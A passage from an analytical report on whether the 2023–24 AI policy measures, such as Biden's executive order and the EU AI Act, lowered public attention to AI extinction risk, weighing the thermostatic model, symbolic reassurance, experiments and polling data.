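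### The thermostat

People may also want less new policy after a law passes because they have got some of what they wanted. This is the idea behind Christopher Wlezien's thermostatic model, which Soroka and Wlezien (2004), in *Degrees of Democracy*, set out as a formula:

R = P* − P

P* is the level of policy the public prefers, P is the level it gets, and the difference, R = P* − P, is how much more policy the public wants. A thermostat turns the heat on when the room is colder than the setting and off when the room is warm enough. Similarly, when the government does more, public demand for further action should fall, and if the government goes too far, R becomes negative and the public wants less. People can react only to policy they know about, so for AI it is best to treat P as the level they perceive.

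The numbers below are invented and measure AI regulation on a scale from 0 (none) to 100 (the strictest rules anyone has proposed).

| Invented situation | Preferred level (P*) | Perceived level (P) | Demand for more (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the measures | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| People hear of the measures and judge them accurately | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Headlines make the measures seem much stricter than they are | 60 | 55 | 5 |
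| People judge the measures accurately, but new models alarm them | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| People never hear of the measures | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| People who judged the measures accurately hear that most have been repealed | 60 | 15 | 45 |

When people judge the measures accurately, demand falls from 50 to 30. They still want a lot more regulation, so they hardly think the problem is handled. For demand to fall nearly to zero, people have to overestimate what the government has done. Edelman's theory adds a way for this to happen in the thermostat model, because symbolic reassurance would raise the perceived level of policy above the real one.

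Demand is 50 in three of the situations, for three different reasons. If a poll found that Americans wanted as much new AI regulation in late 2024 as in early 2023, it could be because they had never heard of the executive order, or because they had heard of it but faster progress in AI had made them want stricter rules. Pollsters usually ask whether the government does too much or too little, which measures R, and hardly ever ask how much policy people want in total. To separate the explanations, a survey would also have to ask what people knew about the law.

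The model does not predict attention, which can change independently of demand for new regulation. Someone who wants less new regulation than before may still read every article about AI. Attention matters in the model mainly because people have to notice what the government does before they can respond to it. Soroka and Wlezien therefore expect stronger responses on issues that people consider important. If attention to AI was already falling in the winter of 2023–24, fewer people would have noticed the European Parliament's vote in March 2024, and the vote would have had less effect on demand.

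The public responds more strongly to policy when people can tell which government is responsible. Soroka and Wlezien expect a weaker response in federal systems, where several governments make policy in the same area and send confusing signals. AI was an extreme case, since anyone following it in 2024 had to keep track of the White House, Brussels and international summits. Americans may not have counted a European law as part of current policy (P).

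However, people do not need to read legislation for the thermostat to work. In Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Soroka and Wlezien discuss their later research, which finds that television and newspapers give a good signal of the direction of national policy and that the whole public responds to it, including people who are not especially well informed.

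But people may also use the party in power as a shortcut. Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin (2025), in *What moves (spending) mood?*, studied American opinion on spending for education, the environment, health and welfare between 1973 and 2019. Opinion on the four subjects tended to move together. The researchers attribute this about equally to parallel changes in how much spending people wanted and to their reactions to social spending as a whole. The president's party also made a difference. Support for more spending tended to fall under Democrats and rise under Republicans. The researchers suggest that people may rely more on these general cues when an issue gets little attention.

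This could easily mislead someone studying the repeal of Biden's order. An American who had never heard of the order might have wanted more AI regulation after January 2025 simply because a Republican was president. In a poll, that would look the same as a reaction to the repeal. The risk is smaller if people did not see AI as a party issue. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* argues that a change of party in government produces no thermostatic response on nonpartisan issues, because people do not expect the new government's policy to differ. A rise in demand for regulation would then be better evidence that people had noticed the repeal.

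### The newsroom runs out of events

Adopting a law can also reduce public attention without changing anyone's mind, because it leaves journalists with fewer reasons to publish a story today rather than next month. While a bill is in progress, drafts, leaks, disputes, deadlines, agreements and votes all give them something to report, and politicians want to be quoted on each. Background articles on the bill's purpose tend to run alongside this coverage. Once the bill becomes law, officials and technical committees take over and produce guidance that few readers want to hear about.

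In the nine months between Biden's signing of the executive order and the AI Act's entry into force, reporters had two summits, a deal among the EU's negotiators and two votes to cover. The Act's next important date came six months later, when the first bans began to apply. A reporter covering AI policy in Brussels would have had much less to write about in the autumn of 2024, whatever she thought of the risk.

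The environmental writer Donella Meadows described a similar cycle that involves no law. In her account, journalists discover a new problem, seek out extremists and exaggerate their warnings, report a backlash, then drop the subject until they can discover it again. If she is right, coverage of AI catastrophe might have collapsed in 2024 even if there had been no bill to report on.

She also says that the excitement after the first Earth Day in 1970 lasted almost a decade. Resources' *Environment an Enduring Concern* recounts that the United States passed several strong environmental laws in those years, so adopting one law doesn't have to end coverage of a subject if another bill is on its way. An AI safety institute might also keep AI risk in the news if it publishes alarming test results.

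The newsroom mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. Meadows was giving her impression of the media, and Soroka and Wlezien found that coverage reflects the direction of policy, which doesn't show how much coverage there is after a bill passes. A good test would count articles about legislation separately from articles about AI catastrophe in general. If the mechanism is right, the number of articles about legislation should fall most sharply after adoption and briefly recover whenever a deadline arrives.

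### What each mechanism predicts

Three of the four mechanisms predict that attention will fall, so a fall in attention alone cannot show which one is at work. Concern is more useful, since only symbolic reassurance implies that people will worry less because a government has acted. If attention fell while concern stayed high, that would be evidence against symbolic reassurance and for either the newsroom explanation or the discouragement that Downs described.

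Most of the entries below are inferences. Downs and Edelman did not write about repeal, and only the thermostatic model makes an explicit prediction about policy demand.

| Mechanism | Attention | Concern | Demand for more policy | Effect of repeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downs's cycle | Falls from its peak with or without a law, but stays above its original level | Eases from its peak; discouraged people may remain worried | Weakens as people learn what a solution would cost | Little, unless it comes with a dramatic event |
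| Symbolic reassurance | Falls after a well-publicised measure, among people who heard of it | Falls among the same people | Falls among the same people | Worry returns if the repeal is well publicised |
| Thermostatic model | No prediction | No prediction | Falls as people see policy increase, if what they want stays the same | Demand rises if people notice |
| Newsroom | Falls when the supply of events ends; brief recoveries at later deadlines | No direct change | No direct change | A short burst of coverage |

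## Do people lose interest when they believe that government has acted?

Edelman supported his idea of symbolic reassurance mostly with examples, but psychologists have since tested something close to it in experiments. They usually give people news about energy, the climate or the economy, then ask how worried they are, or how much they want to know or do. In two older cases, governments also adopted large measures on a frightening problem and the public then turned to other things. These were American environmental law after 1970 and the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests above ground.

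### Leaning on the government

Most people cannot fully understand a financial collapse or an oil spill, or do much about one. Shepherd and Kay (2014) argue in *When government confidence undermines public involvement in modern disasters* that people in this position use the government as a "psychological crutch". They found that in both the economic crisis of the time and the 2010 BP oil spill, people who saw the government as competent and able to act were less inclined to learn about the crisis or get involved.

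*Stories of Policy Success and Failure* (Thorson and Pralle, 2024) compares people who read about competent handling of a disaster with people who read about incompetent handling. The stories of competence may have calmed their readers, as the claim about AI requires. But the stories of incompetence may instead have alarmed theirs, in which case the result is weak evidence of how people react to a new law.

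Two years earlier, Shepherd and Kay, in *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance*, had proposed how this kind of disengagement might happen. People who don't understand an issue feel dependent on the government to deal with it. Because depending on something they distrust is uncomfortable, they come to trust the government more. They then avoid news about the issue because it might undermine that trust.

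To test whether confusion raises trust, they had 48 students read about two obscure forms of nuclear fusion, either in plain words or in heavy jargon. The students who read the jargon understood less but trusted Canada's energy agencies more to manage the technology (6.3 against 5.4 on a nine-point scale). Another 46 students read about a biofuel, with much the same result. The gap in trust was 0.61 standard deviations in both experiments, a medium-sized effect by psychologists' standards.

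To test avoidance, they told 163 American adults that the country had either 40 or 240 years of recoverable oil left. The participants then rated statements such as "I would rather not know just how bad it is". Among those told 40 years, people who found the management of natural resources complicated were more likely to prefer not to know. Finding it complicated made no clear difference among those told 240 years.

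AI risk seems to fit this theory well. In 2023, famous scientists told the public that something very hard to understand was also extremely urgent, which is when Shepherd and Kay would expect people to avoid the subject. However, people in these experiments did so without first hearing about a new law or summit. If the same happened with AI, people would have begun avoiding the subject in the summer of 2023, before Biden signed his order. The theory makes it more plausible that people assume somebody is in charge, but less plausible that the landmark measures led them to assume it.

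The evidence is also weak. In the two student experiments, the p-values for trust were 0.04 and 0.05, and the p-value for the oil result was 0.05, so all three only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. Studies of fewer than 50 people that barely reach this threshold tend to overstate the true effect.

### Good news about the climate

Climate researchers have argued for years about whether frightening or hopeful messages do more to get people involved, and *Can you picture it* (Troy et al., 2025) describes the debate as ongoing. Some scholars warn that fear makes people feel helpless, while others worry that people will become complacent without a sense of threat.

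The best evidence for the worry about complacency comes from Hornsey and Fielding's *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (2016). Global carbon emissions had stopped growing in 2014 for the first time in 40 years, so they had real good news to test. In a survey of 574 people, they found that those with stronger negative emotions were more motivated to reduce emissions, while hope had a much weaker relationship with motivation. They then gave 431 people an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress on emissions. People who read the optimistic message saw climate change as less of a risk to themselves, and were less distressed and less motivated to act on it, than people who read the pessimistic one.

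The comparison is again between good news and bad news, although this experiment did include a neutral message. For AI, the comparison that matters is between people who heard that governments had acted and people who heard nothing about it. People who missed the news about the executive order in October 2023 read about unrelated things, such as football or the war in Gaza, rather than about government failure.

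The optimistic message was also about emissions, which are the problem itself, whereas a government can adopt a law without making any progress on the problem. Some advice for climate campaigners is to talk about the efforts people are making rather than the progress already made, because news of progress can weaken motivation. The EU AI Act and the Biden executive order were almost entirely efforts. If the distinction holds, they should have reassured people less than the news about emissions did, unless the headlines made them sound like progress.

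Buchanan and Russo (2015), in *Going the extra green mile*, tested how people respond to news about what the government itself has done. They asked 125 Americans how responsible the government was for saving energy, then showed them either ten actions it had taken on greenhouse gases or ten failures to act. People who read about the failures were more willing to save energy at home than those who read about the actions, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, depending on whether the task was easy or took some effort.

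That is a fairly large effect for ten sentences of text, but the analysis may have inflated it. After the experiment, the researchers dropped 25 of the 125 participants because these people's opinions of the government did not match the text they had read. This would exclude a committed environmentalist who read about ten government actions and still thought the government was doing far too little, as well as someone who read about ten failures and remained satisfied. The first person was probably keener than average to save energy and the second less keen, so excluding both widens the gap between the groups even if the text changed nobody's mind.

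Buchanan and Russo explain the result as compensation, meaning that people do more when they think someone else is doing too little. In an earlier survey, they asked 212 Americans what they would do if the government fell short on the environment. Nearly two-thirds said they would increase their own efforts, and only two people said they would do less. This explanation seems hard to apply to AI. Someone who thinks the government neglects the climate can turn down the heating, but most people can do very little at home to make up for a weak AI law.

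### Settling for a milder policy

A better model of the landmark measures would be an experiment in which people hear about a mild policy and then say whether they still want a strong one. Three researchers ran six such experiments, mostly on climate policy. The strong policy was a carbon tax of $40 a ton, and the mild one was a "nudge" in which electricity companies would sign customers up for renewable energy unless they opted out.

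In the first experiment, 201 Americans imagined they were policymakers. When they could choose only between the tax and nothing, 70% chose the tax. When they could also adopt the nudge, only 55% chose the tax, even though they could adopt both. A repeat with 800 people found smaller gaps of about eight points, which could have been due to chance.

The next experiment, with 802 people, gave the clearest result. All of them read a description of the tax's costs, such as higher prices for transport and heating. Support for the tax fell from 45% to 26% when the nudge was available. But when the nudge was about pensions rather than energy, support for the tax stayed at 44%, so people were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. They seem to have treated the energy nudge as a less costly substitute for the tax.

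The researchers found the same pattern among experts when they recruited 641 graduates of an American school of public policy, more than half of whom had held jobs that influenced policy. The tax was supported by 76% of those who considered it first and 59% of those who considered the nudge first. Across all the climate experiments, the average effect was 0.30 standard deviations.

The effect disappeared in the last experiment when people learned how little the nudge would do. Support for the tax was 70% among people who considered the tax first and 60% among those who considered the nudge first. It was 72% among people who considered the nudge first but also read that most emissions came from other sources. Reading this did not make them like the nudge any less.

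This is the best evidence that a weak measure can reduce support for a strong one, since the experiments were larger than most of the others and had a proper baseline. For AI, the voluntary promises at Seoul could be like the nudge, and a law limiting how companies train models could be like the tax. Some people who would otherwise support the law might then decide that promises are enough. Accurate reporting should weaken the effect. A reader who learned that the British institute was not a regulator and could not stop a release was in much the same position as the people who learned how little the nudge would do.

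However, the experiments measured support for a policy rather than worry about the problem. Someone can be as worried about the climate as ever and still be glad to avoid a tax, so the thermostatic model would predict much the same result. The researchers also think cost is a large part of the explanation, because people who want to avoid an expensive solution are tempted to believe in a cheap one. A carbon tax would raise almost everyone's bills, whereas a rule for a handful of AI companies would cost most voters little, at least visibly, so they would have less reason to look for a substitute. Those who would have had to pay for something stricter, such as AI companies and governments that hoped to attract them, had the strongest motive to believe in voluntary promises.

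### Success stories that changed little

Thorson and Pralle's pilot experiment is the closest to the claim about AI, because it tests the effect of news about existing laws and includes a direct question about urgency. The 398 American participants each read a short *USA Today*-style article on child health, schools or clean water. Half of the articles said that a federal law had succeeded, and had the word "Success" stamped over a picture of Congress. The others described the same law as a failure and had a corresponding stamp.

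People believed the articles, rating the law 3.8 out of 5 if the article called it a success and 2.1 if it called it a failure. Those who read about a failure also trusted the government less to handle the issue, by 0.45 points on a five-point scale. If the claim about AI is right, they should then have found the issue more urgent than people who read about a success.

They did not. The researchers asked whether the issue was a big problem, whether respondents were personally very concerned about it, and whether it was urgent to address it. The average was 4.0 out of 5, and it made no difference which article people had read. Nor did it affect their willingness to follow, join in with or give money to a charity that worked on the issue. (The abstract appears to have lost a "not" and reads as if there had been an effect, but the results are clear.)

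So people can come to believe that a law works, and trust the government more as a result, without thinking the problem is any less urgent. This is the opposite of what Shepherd and Kay found. It also contradicts the last step in the claim about AI, that people feel less urgency about a problem once they believe it is handled.

This single pilot is limited evidence. With about 200 people in each group, it had a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, but would often have missed one half that size. It also dealt with familiar problems, such as schools and drinking water. Most Americans have had decades to decide how much they care about these, and one article is unlikely to change that. In 2023 most people had only just heard of AI risk, and their opinions may have been easier to change.

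The study also had no control group, though Thorson and Pralle planned to add one in the full experiment. They suggest that any article about clean water, whether the news is good or bad, may remind people that clean water matters. If so, both groups may have ended up more concerned than people who read nothing, and news about an AI law could also have raised concern by reminding people that governments thought AI was dangerous.

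These results don't settle whether government action calms people. Any effects are modest, and the best evidence is for an effect on support for stronger policy. The evidence on worry itself comes from comparisons between good news and bad news, and the one experiment that measured people's sense of urgency after news of a successful law found no effect.

### The American environment after 1970

An experiment that lasts a few minutes could miss the effect of believing that the government is dealing with a problem, because that belief might take years to sink in. Polls on the environment can show slower changes, since pollsters questioned Americans repeatedly while Congress was passing major environmental laws.

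In 1965, Gallup asked people which three of ten national problems most needed the government's attention, and 17% chose air and water pollution. In April 1970, just after the first Earth Day, 53% did, ranking it second to crime. Congress then passed several strong laws, and the country spent billions of dollars on pollution control. Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, reviewed what had happened to public opinion by 1977. A year later, Robert Cameron Mitchell surveyed 1,076 Americans for the institute, repeating many of the older questions.

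| What pollsters measured | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | What are the biggest problems? (people name their own) | Pollution falls sharply after 1970 |
| Concern | Is air pollution "very serious"? | 34% in 1973; 66% in 1976; about a third in 1978 |
| Belief in progress | Has the nation made progress against pollution? | 50% in 1972; 59% in 1976; 72% in 1978 |
| Demand for policy | Is it worth paying higher prices to protect the environment? | 60% in 1975; 68% in 1977; 62% in 1978 |

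Attention to the environment fell sharply, but support for protecting it held up. In 1977, 47% of Americans still thought the government spent too little on the environment, despite a huge increase in spending, and only 11% thought it spent too much. Resources for the Future said attention fell because unemployment and the cost of living had become more pressing and the environment had received little prominent news coverage since 1972. It did not blame the new laws.

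The figures for concern are harder to interpret. Between 1973 and 1976, the share of people who called air pollution very serious almost doubled, even as more people came to believe that the country was making progress. This should not have happened if a belief in progress makes people complacent. The pattern from 1976 to 1978 looks much more like reassurance. Belief in progress rose again, the share who called air pollution very serious fell by half, and the share who called pollution "not serious" rose from 6% to nearly 20%.

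Part of the fall may be due to a change in survey method. The 1978 figures come from a different survey, which asked about pollution alongside inflation and unemployment at a time when inflation had passed 10%. Mitchell saw growing optimism in the results but no loss of support. Two-thirds of his respondents disagreed that environmental problems were "not as serious as some people would have us believe".

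By January 1996, the environment ranked fourteenth out of fifteen national problems in one poll. Everett Carll Ladd and Karlyn Bowman, writing for Resources for the Future that June, called it a "settled" issue. They meant that almost everyone now agreed on the goal, and that people who agree on a goal tend to leave the means to elected representatives. Most Americans, for instance, wanted toxic waste sites cleaned up but had no opinion on the details of the law that funded the cleanup.

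Ladd and Bowman's account is perhaps the most convincing description of perceived resolution in any of the older cases. The Americans they describe considered the issue settled even though they did not think that the air was clean. They thought that the people in charge broadly shared their aims, and stopped checking. Reaching that point also took about 25 years of laws, agencies and visible results, whereas only nine months passed between Biden's order and the AI Act's entry into force.

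Ladd and Bowman add that a settled issue can come back if people think their leaders have stopped caring about it. Their example is the early 1980s, when many Americans felt that two of President Reagan's appointees, James Watt at the Interior Department and Anne Gorsuch Burford at the Environmental Protection Agency, did not share their commitment to the environment. The issue then regained its national intensity, though this hardly showed in how people voted. In 1984, only 4% of voters said the environment was the issue that mattered most to them, compared with 10% in 1988.

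In 2000, Gallup suggested that progress may have lowered concern. The share of Americans who saw a great deal of progress on environmental problems had risen from 14% in 1990 to 26%, and the share who said the government did too little had fallen from 68% in 1992 to 58%. Worry about most kinds of pollution was a few points lower than in 1989. But Gallup thought the Exxon Valdez oil spill was perhaps the main reason worry had been so high in 1989, and worry about global warming and rain forests had risen since then.

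The yearly figures do show a possible connection. Between April 1999 and April 2000, the share who saw a great deal of progress fell by ten points, and worry about air pollution rose by seven. This fits the idea that believing in progress keeps worry down, but people who become more worried for some other reason might also see less progress. Worry about air pollution had also differed by five points between two polls taken a month apart in 1999, so a seven-point change over a year is weak evidence.

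### Nuclear weapons after the test ban

Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel to AI risk than dirty rivers are, because the feared catastrophe had not happened. After the American hydrogen bomb tests at Bikini in 1954, a protest movement spread through much of the world. In Britain, as many as 150,000 people joined the marches from Aldermaston, the site of a nuclear weapons laboratory. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. By the end of the decade the movement had shrunk to a fraction of its size, though these countries had far more warheads than they needed to destroy one another.

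Some writers attribute the loss of interest mainly to the treaty. Studio C Chicago's *Paul Boyer*, a profile of the historian, says that the treaty ended the spread of anti-nuclear feeling while the spread of the weapons "continued unimpeded". But in the profile Boyer himself spoke of the treaty together with the arms control talks and treaties that followed it. On that view, people had a new reason every few years to believe that statesmen had the problem under control.

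*From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) examined the American public's long quiet about nuclear weapons between 1963 and 1980. Foreign Policy In Focus' *When the Left Turned Its Back on Nuclear Disarmament* quotes Boyer calling one possible explanation, that the danger really had diminished, "the most reassuring answer". He then contrasted treaty-making with the real world of nuclear arms, and clearly did not think the public had been right to relax.

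The treaty was one of several causes. According to Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, some activists were exhausted after a decade of campaigning and went back to private life, and others left to campaign against the Vietnam War. Many activists, like the general public, took the treaty and the thaw between Washington and Moscow as signs that the nuclear crisis was over. The article does not estimate how much the treaty contributed.

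Timing helps somewhat to separate these causes. In the spring of 1962, about 200,000 people took part in Easter marches in thirteen countries. In 1964, the year after the treaty, half a million marched in twenty countries, so the treaty evidently did not reassure campaigners at once. Peace Magazine dates the decline from the mid-1960s, when the United States was sending large numbers of troops to Vietnam. The war therefore fits the timing of the decline at least as well as the treaty does.

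The general public may have relaxed earlier than the marchers did. The Wisconsin Historical Society's *Living Under a Mushroom Cloud* gives Gallup figures of 64% for 1959 and 16% for 1964, apparently for the share of Americans preoccupied with nuclear war. Two polls five years apart can't show when the share fell. But the Cuban missile crisis ended peacefully in October 1962, months before the treaty, and the Society dates the beginning of the end of the Atomic Age to then. People who had just lived through the crisis might well have felt safer even without a treaty.

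The treaty also stopped a dangerous activity, which the landmark measures on AI had not done by 2024. Nuclear tests in the open air had spread radioactive fallout, and people who marched mainly because of fallout had largely won. Later tests took place underground, so mushroom clouds disappeared from the news. Some of the decline may therefore have happened because demands were met, and some because there was less to photograph. Neither explanation requires people to have mistakenly believed that the danger of nuclear war had passed.

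Nuclear protest revived in the late 1970s, while the treaty was still in force. Peace Magazine attributes this to contamination from nuclear power plants, the return of the Cold War, and the end of the Vietnam War, which gave peace groups time for other causes. If the treaty had been the main reason people were quiet, they should have resumed protesting because it failed or was withdrawn. Instead, attention seems to have returned because people had new events to fear and campaigners had time to talk about them.

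### How much of this applies to AI?

In every experiment, participants had to read the news that was supposed to affect them. In Thorson and Pralle's, 90% could say afterwards which law the article was about. Few people who glanced at a headline about the AI Act in March 2024 would have done as well. Even if one adult in five took in the news that governments had acted on AI, and it lowered their sense of urgency by 0.3 standard deviations, the size of the effect in the carbon tax experiments, the average for the whole population would fall by only 0.06 standard deviations. Two ordinary polls of 1,000 people each would usually fail to detect a change that small, so reassurance could be real and still explain very little of a large drop in public interest.

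The older cases differ from AI in the same way, because people knew about the danger or could see the results for themselves. Americans in the 1960s knew a good deal about nuclear weapons, and surveys from 1938 to 1988 found extremely high public awareness of nuclear issues. Anyone who lived near a dirty river in 1970 could see by 1980 whether it was cleaner. Hardly anyone had direct experience of the AI measures, which mostly concerned what companies told officials, or of the catastrophe they were meant to prevent.

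Lack of personal experience could make people either easier or harder to reassure. As Edelman pointed out, they can't check a reassuring headline against their own experience. But they also have little to reassure them. Respondents who told pollsters in 1978 that the country had made progress against pollution could cite years of spending and some cleaner water, whereas nothing an ordinary person could see changed when the AI Act entered into force. The second consideration seems stronger for the general public, because people have to see a headline and believe it before the lack of contrary evidence matters.

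Officials, donors and campaigners did hear about the measures, often in detail, and the policy graduates in the carbon tax experiment showed some willingness to settle for less. If reassurance had a noticeable effect in 2024, it was probably among people like these, and it probably reduced their interest in stronger rules rather than their fear of AI.

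## Did attention to AI risk fall when the measures were adopted?

The figures don't fit well with the idea that the measures made people lose interest in AI risk. If they had, interest should have held up until the autumn of 2023 and then dropped, but worldwide searches for AI extinction peaked five months before Biden signed his order. Americans' worry about extinction fell by about ten percentage points between April 2023 and December 2024, though the surveys are too small and too far apart to tie the fall to any one measure.

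Only figures about extinction or catastrophe can directly show whether attention to AI risk fell. Companies launched AI products throughout 2024, so the total number of articles about AI could have risen even as the number about extinction fell.

### Searches peaked in May 2023

The closest thing to a continuous record of attention is Google Trends, which shows how often people search for a phrase compared with its busiest period. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) charts worldwide searches for "AI extinction" from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement. The Bletchley summit that November had little effect on them.

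Searches were therefore past their peak before governments had adopted any of the measures. The measures could still have kept interest from recovering. The Bletchley summit is a fair test of this, because 28 countries signed a text there about catastrophic harm. Few people seem to have looked up extinction as a result. People may have felt that governments were handling the problem, but they may just as easily not have noticed the summit, or not cared.

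Trippenbach and his colleagues also print the chart without values, so it shows when searches peaked but not how far they had fallen by, say, August 2024. It tracks an English phrase, so it misses most people who search in German or Polish. And people may stop searching for a subject that still worries them.

The same researchers report that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025. They plotted these searches on the same chart as "AI suicide", which jumped that month after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Google Trends scales all the lines on a chart to the single highest point, so the jump in "AI suicide" may have made some real interest in the executive order or the AI Act look like almost none.

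The chart does show well which events prompt people to search. Searches for "AI suicide" also rose in April 2023 and October 2024, each time after news of a particular person's death. Unlike a vote in the European Parliament, these stories were about someone a reader could picture.

Three of the four researchers' affiliations are with groups that campaign or advise on public communication and policy, and their paper argues that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. This gives them some reason to stress how few people search for extinction, but the date of the peak does not depend on that argument. The daily page views that Wikipedia publishes for its article on existential risk from AI would be a good second check.

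### Worry about extinction declined slowly

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. The table lists five of these surveys and the measures that governments adopted or agreed on between one survey and the next.

| Date of survey | Respondents | Very or somewhat concerned | Measures since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|
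| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% | |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% | None |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% | Executive order, Bletchley, safety institutes |
| 14–18 March 2024 | 1,073 | 39% | Political agreement on the AI Act, Parliament's vote |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% | Seoul commitments, Council's vote, AI Act in force |

The starting figure of 46% is fairly solid. In its first survey, YouGov (2023) asked about a pause in AI development just before the question on extinction, and mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics thought this might have frightened people, so YouGov ran a second survey a few days later with the questions in a different order. This time it first let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10% did. The result was again 46%.

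The level probably overstates how worried people were. In the second survey, only 43% were concerned about the human race ending from any cause, fewer than were concerned about AI ending it. YouGov concluded that naming a possible cause makes people more likely to say they are worried about it. This matters less for the trend, since YouGov named AI every time.

The fall from 46% to 36% is unlikely to be due to chance. YouGov gives a margin of error of about four points for the 2024 surveys, and the first survey was so large that its error hardly matters. But none of the later changes is clearly real on its own. The difference between two surveys with four-point margins has a margin of nearly six points, so the drop from 39% to 36% could be sampling error.

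Concern appeared to fall fastest between November 2023 and March 2024, by about a point a month, compared with less than half a point a month before and after. This is these surveys' best evidence for the claim, because those months followed the order and the summit, and the EU agreed on its Act in the middle of them. But the evidence looks much weaker once we include the people who said they were not concerned or not sure.

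| Answer | 3 April 2023 | November 2023 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 46% | 43% | 39% |
| Not very or not at all concerned | 40% | 47% | 44% |
| Not sure | 13% | 11% | About 17% |
| Concerned, as a share of those with an opinion | 53% | 48% | 47% |

(The results that YouGov (2023) published for November list the percentages without labels, so the middle column assumes the same order of answers as in April. The "not sure" figure for March is what remains after the other answers.)

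Over that winter, the "concerned" and "not concerned" groups both shrank, and more people said they were not sure. People who felt reassured should have moved from "concerned" to "not concerned". Some of the change may come from a difference in respondents, because YouGov surveyed adults in November but only adult citizens in March (YouGov 2024). Among people with an opinion, the concerned share hardly changed after November.

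The clearer shift among people with an opinion came between mid-April and 20 November 2023. Biden signed his order only three weeks before the end of that 32-week period. The order could still have caused the shift if people heard about it and relaxed within those three weeks. But concern may also have risen in June, after the extinction statement, and fallen back by September without these five surveys showing it.

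Americans also became less pessimistic about AI in general during 2024. The share who expected its effects on society to be negative fell from 42% in March to 34% in December, when YouGov also found that only 36% were worried about extinction. The decline in worry about extinction may therefore be part of a broader change in attitudes to AI. People may have become less pessimistic partly because they believed governments had dealt with catastrophic risk, or partly because they found chatbots useful at work.

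In December 2024, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were more worried than others, with 49% of them concerned about extinction. They were presumably also the most likely to have heard of the executive order and the AI Act, so if news of the measures had calmed people a lot, we might expect this group to be among the least worried. But they may have started out much more worried. In April 2023, 63% of frequent users of AI tools were concerned, compared with 37% of people who never used them. To test properly whether the measures reassured people, a pollster would have to follow the same well-informed people through 2023 and 2024.

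Concern also did not keep falling for long, since YouGov (2025) measured it at 43% again in June 2025.

### More people thought of AI without prompting

YouGov's question prompts people to think of AI extinction by mentioning it. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that wants the public to know more about such risks, instead asks Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, and counts how many mention AI, robots or computers. According to its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023 and 15% in April 2024.

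By this measure, awareness did not fall after the order, and in April 2024 it was about twice what it had been just after ChatGPT's release. Each survey had only 300 respondents, recruited through the website Prolific, so the true change between April 2023 and April 2024 could be anything from a fall of two or three points to a rise of eight. A large fall over that year is therefore unlikely. But the April 2023 survey came before the extinction statement, so awareness could have risen sharply in June and partly fallen back by the following spring.

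This fits Downs's expectation that interest in a problem settles above its original level. It also suggests that people had not forgotten about AI risk by early 2024. Americans were at least about as likely as a year earlier to think of AI when asked about extinction, but fewer said that the prospect worried them.

### A fall from 67% to 36%?

According to a claim that has circulated online, the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI, found that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. That would be three times the decline in YouGov's surveys, and the strongest sign yet that people had lost their sense of urgency.

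Seismic's published account of its research does not support the comparison. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) presents a survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe. Trippenbach and colleagues, who use the same survey, say it was conducted in June 2025 with about 2,000 people in each of five countries. A single survey cannot measure a change over two years, so the 67% must have come from an earlier one, perhaps with a different question and different countries.

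Their own paper does not contain the figure either. It describes concern about loss of control as "holding steady" at around 60% in various polls, and cites Seismic's report as one of its sources. This seems incompatible with concern having halved to 36%, unless the two claims are based on different questions.

Changing the question can easily produce a fall of this size. In August 2023, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a short item from a Florida radio station, YouGov found that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans thought AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. In YouGov's survey that November, 43% of adults were concerned that it would end the human race. Most of this gap of more than 30 points would come from the wording, because people can think that something might happen one day without being worried about it.

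The 67% and 36% figures should not count as evidence that concern fell until someone produces the question and sample behind each. Mismatched comparisons are easy to make in this field. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) draws on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies, yet names a lack of high-quality tracking studies as one of the main gaps. It reports mixed evidence on how attitudes to AI were changing.

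### Coverage of AI in general kept growing

Counts of news articles would be the best test of whether reporters stopped covering AI risk, but the ones that reach into 2024 cover AI as a whole. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) collected 22,230 articles from the AI pages of ten outlets, including Wired, The Verge and TechCrunch, up to July 2024. It found that discussion of AI had increased greatly, and that business and investment, as well as governance and regulation, had become more prominent topics in recent years.

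This collection counts an article about a start-up's funding the same as an article about extinction. When the study sorts articles by topic, it also groups everything from ChatGPT's release to July 2024 into one period. The extinction statement, the order, Bletchley and the adoption of the AI Act all fall within that period, so the topic data cannot show how coverage changed from one to the next. The collection that showed the surge of early 2023 ends too soon to settle the question. Without a monthly count of stories about AI catastrophe for 2024, it remains unclear whether coverage fell after the measures were adopted.

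Two poll series on AI in general have similar limits, because neither separates worry about extinction from other worries about AI. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. Gallup (2026), in a survey with Bentley University, reports that attitudes improved for two years before cooling in 2026. These results are compatible, because opinion could have worsened sharply before 2024 and then recovered a little.

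### Could better data settle the timing?

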